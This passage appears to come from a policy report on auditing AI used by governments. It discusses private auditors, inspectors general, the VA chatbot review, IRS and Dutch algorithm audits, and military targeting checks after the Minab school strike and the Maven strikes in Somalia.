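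| Level | How auditors work | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend weeks or a few months on a system, largely trusting the company's account | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gather their own evidence over several months | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Have full access and monitor the company for years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
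| 4 | Assume that the company will cheat if it can | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. Audits at the first two levels depend on the developer not deceiving its auditors, but a developer that planted a loyalty would be deceiving them. The audits available today therefore can't rule out the planted loyalty that the Foundation fears.

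Even a level 1 audit would cost at least as much as the Small Business Administration's whole $300,000 contract for its fraud-detection pilot. Agencies that use the same model should share the cost of auditing it, and each should then audit its own workflow.

The main objection to private auditors is that they may go easy on the companies that pay them. ProPublica found evidence of this in FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use. Each vendor pays an accredited firm to assess its product. ProPublica reported that Microsoft, for example, used the firm Kratos to guide it through the authorisation process. Microsoft also used Kratos for the annual assessments afterwards.

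A former government reviewer says that in 2020 Kratos and another assessor privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed to assess GCC High, Microsoft's cloud service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a client in an official report. Kratos still recommended the product. Kratos denies that it would approve anything it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it cooperated throughout. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents the case as a warning for agencies now adopting AI.

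The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, replies that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. A stronger reply is that the government's own reviewers, whom Microsoft was not paying, also yielded. They concluded in late 2024 that they lacked confidence in the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it that December, largely because agencies were already using it. Changing who paid the assessors would not have solved that problem, so an agency should finish the audit before it depends on the system.

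Who pays the auditor still matters. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay, but only for audits at level 3 and above, none of which are feasible now. Having the buying agency pay would only partly solve the problem, because the agency has the same reasons to go easy on the system as when it runs its own red team. A legislature or budget office could set the money aside, and a body outside the agency could choose the auditor.

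The audited organisation should not decide whether to publish the results. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites research on 391 employers that found only 5% had posted an audit report and 96% of the posted audits showed passing ratios. Employers with bad results may not have posted them.

Auditors should also publish any refusal to give them access. Under this rule, an assessor that could not get the information it needed from Microsoft would have had to say so in its official report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason.

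## Inspectors general and public audit offices

A vendor can turn away a private auditor, but it is much harder to refuse an *inspector general*, a watchdog inside a US government department. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general the right to see their department's records and to subpoena documents from its contractors. An inspector general could therefore demand the test results that a vendor left out of its public fact sheet. Department heads generally can't stop an inspector general's audit, but a few, including the secretary of defense, can do so on grounds such as national security.

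Inspectors general publish most of their findings and report to Congress as well as to their department. Legis1, citing the Congressional Research Service, counts 70 inspector general offices. They can recommend that a department switch off an AI system, but the department decides whether to do so.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has the same limit but answers to Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO mostly investigates what members of Congress request or the law requires. It can compare departments, while an inspector general usually knows one department in depth.

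Most countries have a national audit office, which resembles GAO more than an inspector general. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is not a court of law despite its name, examines the ministries' annual reports every year. According to Irrgang's *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (2021), it assesses how each minister accounts for spending, management and policy results. It can publish and recommend, but not order. (A few audit offices have more power. Brazil's, for example, can fine officials.)

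### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician might paste in the transcript of a visit and ask for a note, then copy the result into the patient's record.

The department's inspector general opened a review of this practice in mid-October 2025, but a government shutdown soon halted it for over three weeks. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the inspectors read policies, minutes and internal messages and interviewed leaders. The department had no way to measure how much clinical work staff did with the chatbots, so the inspectors looked for indirect signs. An online discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users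 in 90 days. Staff had also shared 135 prompts (instructions for a chatbot) through an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care.

On 15 January 2026, before they had finished their work, the inspectors published a short warning memo, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It reported that the hospitals had no formal process to report, track and respond to safety problems with generative AI. The department had also introduced the chatbots without coordinating with its own National Center for Patient Safety. The memo made no recommendations, but the department soon gave the centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI.

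The full report followed on 11 June. Its central finding was that the department had not classed the chatbots as high-impact AI, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared did a similar job to a tool it had classed that way. That tool, Ambient AI Scribe, was being piloted to listen to a patient's visit and draft the note. Because it was classed as high-impact, it had to go through testing, monitoring and the other federal safeguards.

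Department leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text, which may contain things that nobody said during the visit. One leader said the official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors accepted that M-25-21, the federal memo on AI use, tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but pointed out that it also requires safeguards proportionate to the risk.

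### Why nobody could trace the harm

Patients' records did not show when a chatbot had written a note. The hospitals' safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

That result does not rule out harm from the chatbots, because the system's menu of causes did not include AI. A safety manager may also file a report according to what happened to the patient. If a chatbot left a drug allergy out of a summary, the report might describe only a medication error. The safety centre had asked in 2025 to add AI to the menu, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision.

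The inspectors cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues instead of measuring the chatbots' error rate in VA hospitals. The study found that 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes were fabricated, and that 44% of those fabrications could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. So about 0.66% of sentences had a serious fabrication. In a note of 20 sentences, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0066)²⁰, or about one in eight, if errors occurred independently. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would make the share of affected notes smaller. These figures are a reason for the department to measure its own error rate, but they are not an estimate of it, because Asgari and colleagues tested a different set-up.

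### The recommendations and the reply

The inspectors made three recommendations. The department's target date for all of them is April 2027, 15 months after the warning memo.

| Recommendation | Department's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle; a working group will write guidance, with testing requirements and penalties for misuse | What limits apply until then |
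| Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the scribe should be adapted for the chatbots | Agreed; the same group will write guidance on checking quality before and during use | Whether the department will class the chatbots as high-impact |
| Add AI risks to existing patient-safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed; the safety centre is leading an update of the reporting system | Whether notes will show that AI wrote them |

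The recommendations are mild. To comply with the second, the department need only evaluate whether it needs safeguards, and it could decide that it doesn't. The inspectors did not explicitly recommend marking AI-written notes, even though they had explained that the department could not readily detect patterns of error without this. A new "AI" category in the reporting system will count only cases where someone already suspects AI.

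By June the main changes were better contact between the AI teams and the safety centre, and safety information in the materials for upcoming AI releases. The new reporting category and a campaign to teach staff about AI errors were still only planned. Robles (2026) reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department is expanding its use of the scribe and wants a department-wide contract for it this year. Wider use of the scribe could reduce the risk from the chatbots, since clinicians with a purpose-built tool have less reason to paste transcripts into a general one.

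In April, between the warning memo and the full report, the department told FedScoop that it complied with the federal rules on high-impact AI. This could be true even though the inspectors found the chatbots unsafe to leave unsupervised, because the department had not labelled them high-impact. Readers of a compliance statement should therefore check it against the tools that staff use.

An inspector cannot do this for every tool. The VA's inventory lists 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*). The review of two chatbots took eight months. At that pace, one team would need more than 120 years to review them all.

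### Missing test records at the tax agency

The IRS, the federal tax agency, has its own inspector, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). According to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), TIGTA oversees everything the IRS does to run the tax system and recommends fixes for management problems.

In September 2026 TIGTA published a review of how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of the five uses in the sample had documents describing how staff had tested it. IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks.

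Five cases are too few to estimate what share of IRS AI uses have test documents. Even if TIGTA chose the cases at random, the share could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. But four of the five lacked these records, which is enough to show that the IRS did not reliably keep them. Without the records, nobody can confirm that the checks were adequate.

The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures for checking data and says it has done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline.

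Other reviews of the IRS found gaps that would make it hard for any auditor to judge its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, 65 of which the agency had not publicly reported. Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* describes a TIGTA review of the agency's customer-service chatbots. TIGTA could not readily tell whether the chatbots worked well because the IRS had set no performance measures for them and the data it collected were unreliable.

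### Thirteen AI purchases

Two senators asked GAO to examine how federal agencies buy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. GAO staff analysed 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

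None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, such as which contract terms secured rights to data or which tests to require. Officials said their policies did not require it. One agency could therefore repeat a mistake that another had already made. GAO recommended that each agency start collecting these lessons, and all four agreed.

GAO's legal access let it choose cases for the review from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Defense Department, which does not have to publish an inventory of its AI. GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is across government. The review took 18 months, and the newest contract dated from February 2025. That delay matters less for a study of purchasing habits than it would for a test of a model, which the vendor might have replaced by then.

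### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework of requirements for a sound algorithm, covering governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access and backups, and ethics. The Court then checked real algorithms against it. The Court also published the framework, so agencies could test themselves before an audit.

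In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that three of nine algorithms used by government bodies met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The Court deliberately chose different types of algorithm, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government*, 2022).

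The minister responsible for digitisation immediately promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings. A parliamentary committee then sent her written questions about the audit, and she answered them in October (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The government also began work on a common framework for using algorithms and set aside money for an independent regulator.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that they were using or had used 433 systems, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations said they had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5%, or about 22, appeared in the public register of algorithms.

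The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, presumably because the EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on high-risk ones. The American rules have the same weakness. The 2024 study was a survey and did not retest the nine algorithms, so it doesn't establish whether the agencies fixed the six that failed. But it does show that a well-received audit of nine systems had not made careful risk assessment routine across the government.

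### What records can and cannot prove

The three American reviews of chatbots, tax systems and purchases relied on documents and interviews. None sampled the AI's real outputs to check whether they were right. The Dutch framework goes further because it covers the model and its data, but a system can meet basic requirements and still decide many cases badly.

An auditor can conclude more from missing records than from complete ones. An agency with no test results can't justify its confidence in the system, but an agency with many may still have run tests that were too easy or measured the wrong thing. Michigan could have documented MiDAS completely, and the system would still have treated discrepancies as fraud.

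Reviewing records costs less than redoing cases, can cover many systems, and often reveals why something went wrong. The VA inspectors could not have learned from an error rate alone that the AI teams had barely spoken to the patient-safety centre. Auditors also need to know what an agency promised before they can say whether it delivered.

Still, public auditors could check results more often than they do. GAO used invented applicants to test what the insurance marketplaces actually did, and Michigan's auditor general looked at how judges had ruled on fraud determinations made by computer. The VA inspectors had access to medical records, and their four-person team included a doctor.

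They could not have drawn a random sample of AI-written notes, because the notes were not marked as such. But they could have asked 100 clinicians who use the chatbots for the last summary each had produced with one, and had doctors compare each summary with the patient's record. If one summary in eight contained a serious fabrication, the first 23 summaries checked would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If all 100 were sound, the true rate would probably be below 3%. Clinicians might hand over their better examples, so a clean result would be less reassuring than one from a random sample, but a bad result would be hard to dismiss.

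### The dismissals of January 2025

An inspector general's right to see records does little good if the inspector is afraid to use it. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general for Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration.

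The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that the president had plainly broken this law. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether a Federal Trade Commission member was lawfully dismissed.

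The Supreme Court sided with the president in that case on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can no longer require a president to have a good reason for removing the commission's members. The protection for inspectors general differs because it requires notice and an explanation but doesn't limit the reasons for removal. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether their protection is constitutional, though it probably helps the government's argument that it isn't. The inspectors' own lawsuit was still open in July 2026.

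The White House called the dismissed inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Their replacements have raised the concern that they are too close to the administration. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, was a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now oversees. At the Education Department, the president replaced an acting inspector general who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation. Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of the administration, says staff numbers across the inspectors' offices have fallen by about 12%.

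The chatbot review is some evidence that the system still works. The inspectors opened it after the Senate had confirmed Mason, and they publicly criticised decisions by the department's leaders. But its recommendations were mild, and outsiders cannot know which reviews an office chose not to start. One critical report about two chatbots, which cause little partisan conflict, is weak evidence of how the office would treat an AI system that the president had championed.

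Anyone judging an inspector's report should find out who appointed the inspector, whether officials withheld anything, and which risky systems the office has not examined. Members of Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine a system that matters a great deal to the administration, although the president's allies in Congress may not want to.

### When auditors use the AI they audit

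The VA inspectors disclosed in an appendix that they had used Copilot Chat, one of the two chatbots they were criticising, to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire answers for the same report. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the office also uses Copilot Chat in its inspections of medical facilities.

This is less hypocritical than it sounds, because the inspectors took much the same kind of precautions they were asking of the hospitals. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the original material. They also said their use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for any decision. That may well be right, but agencies give the same reason when they remove the high-impact label from their own tools, and an outsider can't verify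 it in either case.

The more serious problem is that inspectors who use the same AI tool as the people they inspect may miss the same things. Suppose Copilot tends to leave out certain details, such as doubts mentioned only in passing. A doctor who uses it to summarise a patient's file may miss the patient's doubt about a drug, and an inspector who uses it to summarise an interview with that doctor may miss the doctor's doubt about Copilot.

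Asgari and colleagues found that the AI they tested omitted 3.5% of sentences containing relevant clinical information. If a doctor's tool and an inspector's tool each missed 3.5% of important details independently, both would miss the same detail about 0.12% of the time (0.035 × 0.035). If both tools were the same model with the same weakness, both could miss the same detail up to 3.5% of the time, nearly 30 times as often.

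Checking each statement in an AI's summary against the source will catch fabrications but not omissions. To find omissions, someone has to read the source first and then look for its main points in the summary. An audit office could have staff do this for a random sample of transcripts, without seeing the AI's summary until they have written down their own findings. It could also use a model from a different developer than the model being audited. That would help less if both models learned from similar data, so the human sample is more important.

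## Testing and incident investigation in militaries

Armies need inspectors, as hospitals and tax agencies do, even though an enemy exploits every weakness it finds and an army that keeps losing has to work out why. Wars are too rare to expose most faults quickly, and a defeat is hard to interpret because the software, the plan, the supplies or the weather could have caused it.

Armies learn even less about wrongful deaths from battles, because killing the wrong people seldom makes them lose. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack on a vehicle 300 metres away. AI from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds people and vehicles in surveillance footage, had detected the vehicle, which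 human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died had been driving home from work at an olive press. The raid succeeded because al-Baghdadi died, so its outcome gave the army no reason to ask who had been in the vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

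Enemies do publicise civilian deaths, but they have reasons to exaggerate, so an army can dismiss true reports along with false ones.

Commanders also have a military reason to avoid such mistakes, since a strike on the wrong building leaves the intended target intact. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, though better intelligence could explain both trends. But an army can learn from its misidentifications only if someone investigates them.

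### Four checks, in order

The first check is *developmental testing*, in which engineers find out whether a system meets its specification under controlled conditions. To test a tool that finds vehicles in drone footage, for example, they run it on footage in which people have already marked every vehicle, then count the misses and false alarms. The results hold only for similar footage. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Engineers should therefore test on terrain that was not in the model's training data and report the results for each terrain separately.

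In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use the whole system in realistic conditions, with someone playing the enemy. Crootof describes a test in which eight Marines fooled a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. Archive footage of Marines would have included almost none of this behaviour. If the system recommends targets, the test should also cover the officers who approve them. Testers can plant wrong targets in the list, such as a clinic in a former barracks, and count how many the officers approve.

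Lawyers then carry out a *legal review* of whether forces can use the weapon lawfully at all, which depends partly on whether they can aim it at soldiers and not civilians. A lawyer cannot answer this for an AI system without error rates from the first two checks. Software that only recommends targets may also fall outside rules written for weapons. In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny notes that the treaty would not cover systems such as Maven, because the UN definition requires one system to both select and strike a target.

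The last check is the investigation of strikes. US analysts normally review a noteworthy strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target, so a strike that destroys a building targeted by mistake can appear to have succeeded. In the third, analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A commander can also order a "15-6", an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action (Reuters, 2026).

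Of these checks, only incident investigation examines what happened to real people, and it depends on somebody deciding to investigate a strike. A 2020 study of civilian casualties in US operations after 2001 found that most incidents had not been investigated, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. A military could reduce this problem by also investigating a random sample of strikes.

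### What AI changes

The first three checks assume that troops will use the same system that the testers examined. But a vendor can replace an AI model overnight, whereas a tank hardly changes between its test and its first battle. Testers should at least rerun their saved cases after every update, and they should hold another trial with troops when the vendor replaces the model. The contract must require the vendor to announce updates, or the testers will not know when to retest.

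The data can also go out of date while the software stays the same. A tool that passed its test on fresh imagery will recommend a former barracks as a target if nobody has corrected the record. So the test must cover the databases that feed the tool.

AI also produces targets faster than people can check them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* draws on press reports about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. If 1% of proposed targets are mistakes, a staff approving ten a day will make one mistake every ten days and may learn of it before making the next. At 1,000 a day, it will make ten mistakes a day, and thousands more strikes may follow before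 anyone investigates the first. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would occupy 100 analysts for ten hours.

Requiring a person to approve every strike does not solve this. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Crootof describes a 1988 case in which the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* marked an Iranian airliner with a fighter jet icon. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, but they shot the plane down and killed 290 people.

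### The state of the American checks

The Pentagon has cut back several of these checks while expanding its use of AI. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number was back up to 45 by September (Military Times, 2026). The office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four.

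GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) found that the remaining staff were covering more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also have fewer secure rooms for classified work. Military Times adds that the reorganisation closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests required by law. GAO identified a higher risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but reported no confirmed case.

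A second office has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. In February 2026, it had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Three people could not look closely at the more than 200 AI activities on the Pentagon's classified list.

The third check is the Pentagon's programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm, which began with an action plan in August 2022. Crootof writes that the department hired about 166 people for it, and that Hegseth's Pentagon has since scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. The department's inspector general found in May 2026 that the programme had largely lapsed. This matters for AI because the programme was supposed to turn past mistakes into changes in how the military chooses targets, and its plan included using AI to reduce the risk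 to civilians.

Hegseth has a serious argument for moving faster. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the Pentagon should accept more doubt about what it buys so that troops do not go into battle with old equipment. He also expected the cuts to the test office to save $300 million a year. Soldiers can die because a drone they need is still in testing, and GAO does not estimate such losses.

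The argument is strongest for equipment whose failures hurt its users, because soldiers will report a drone that crashes. It is much weaker for a tool that recommends targets, because the people it harms cannot report its errors to the programme office. If the test office can examine only some systems closely, it should start with systems like this.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Iranian officials said more than 175 children and teachers died, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. A letter from 25 US senators, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cited reports of at least 175 deaths,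 including about 120 children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so everything known about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The officials agree that the United States fired the missiles and that its information was out of date. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but the note was in a tool that had no connection to the official target database, and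 no one corrected the database after later reviews of the site. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when Central Command, which ran the war, received it.

Cohen's sources add that the databases displayed warnings to commanders that information on potential targets was badly out of date, and that the commanders went ahead for "expediency". Ignoring such warnings would be more serious than losing a note, but the claim rests on anonymous sources.

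Sources agree less about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the findings Erfan describes.

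Both accounts could be true. The wrong label was years old and could have done harm without AI, but cutting hours of analysis to minutes gives people less chance to notice a playground. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target. Logs could settle this if they recorded where the target came from, which data the software used, whether the officer who approved the strike saw a warning, and how long that officer spent on the decision.

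A random sample of targets would probably have missed the school. If 5% of 1,000 targets had stale records, checking 59 at random would almost certainly have shown that some records were stale, but there was only a 6% chance that the school was among the 59. When a single error can kill more than a hundred people, the military has to screen every target. The software could block any target whose last review is older than a set limit until someone has looked at new imagery. CNN reports that the system only gave a warning and that commanders could proceed anyway. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it. Some targeting experts want more AI at the vetting stage, for example to compare each target with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

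Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### How the investigation stalled

*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) cites an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the standard review within a week, and that these pointed to US responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it, but CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

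The general submitted a report in April. In May the head of Central Command said that the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, and that it was nearly finished. In July the senators gave the Pentagon a week to hand over the full report and an unclassified version. President Trump had said in June that he had seen nothing to suggest US responsibility. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but he doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

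Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, according to CNN's sources, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it to avoid repeating the error. A military can keep evidence about individual blame confidential and still tell every targeting team within days that a database contains old records.

The sources traced the reluctance to 2025, when a third-stage review by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who remember this may hesitate to volunteer another unwelcome finding, so the third stage should start automatically after any credible report of civilian deaths, without an order from the command that carried out the strike.

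### Is the institution at fault, or the AI?

Crootof argues that blaming AI for Minab would be a mistake even if it played a part, because the Pentagon's targeting process was already deeply flawed. In Afghanistan, US strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. In both cases, Crootof writes, people read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they expected. Most of the dangers AI adds are manageable if the institution designs the process to account for the weaknesses of both people and machines.

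The known facts about Minab mostly support this. Removing the AI would not have connected the analyst's note to the target database, and commanders could still have ignored the warnings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, also faults the institution. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades.

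But investigators should still examine the software. If a tool presents a seven-year-old record with the same confidence as a fresh one, that is a design fault the vendor can fix for every command at once. Crootof points out that military contractors are protected from product liability, so a vendor may have little financial reason to look for such faults in the field.

Crootof also proposes compensating civilians harmed by accidents of war. Each mistake would then cost the military money, which would give it something like the signal a company gets from losing customers. But if the military judges the claims itself, it can avoid paying by rejecting them, as it did with Barakat's, so someone outside the chain of command would have to decide.

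### Somalia before and after Project Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi's study, which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), examines this question for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. It uses Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces. The table shows the counts given in Bot Mutiny and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

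| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times the share |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect the larger number of strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Some of those 19 may be due to chance, because with so few strikes, a gap as wide as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear randomly about a quarter of the time.

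Maven might have caused the rise in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the rules changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which loosened the standards for strikes. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

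The study acknowledges this and says establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence here for advocates' claim that Maven made strikes safer, is sound. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted statement includes no figures.

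The existing records allow a better comparison. The "before" period combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would keep the rules roughly constant, although it would leave even fewer strikes to compare.

A sound comparison needs a log of which strikes used Maven. It should cover strikes of the same type, under the same rules, with casualties counted the same way. Reliably detecting a rise from 14% to 21% in the share of strikes that harm civilians would take about 460 strikes with Maven and 460 without, by the formula for pilots given earlier. The comparison should also include proposed strikes that commanders called off, because a list of completed strikes would omit any cases where Maven spotted a family near a target and the commander held fire.

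The military could run a better test without putting anyone at risk. It could give its analysts recorded footage from cases in which investigators later established who was there, show Maven's output to a random half of them, and count how many civilians each half would have targeted.

Outsiders have less and less information for investigating incidents. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Meanwhile, the deputy defense secretary has told Pentagon leaders that Palantir's Maven system will become a "program of record", which makes it a lasting part of the military.

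### Checks that can work on classified systems

Secrecy rules out appeals and most private research, because the people affected do not know which software was involved and researchers cannot access it. Other checks still work if they require no inside information or if people with security clearance carry them out.

| Check | Who can do it | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Planting wrong targets in an exercise | The operational test office | The share that officers approved |
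| Reinvestigating a random sample of strikes | Analysts outside the command that struck | The number checked and the share that hit the wrong target |
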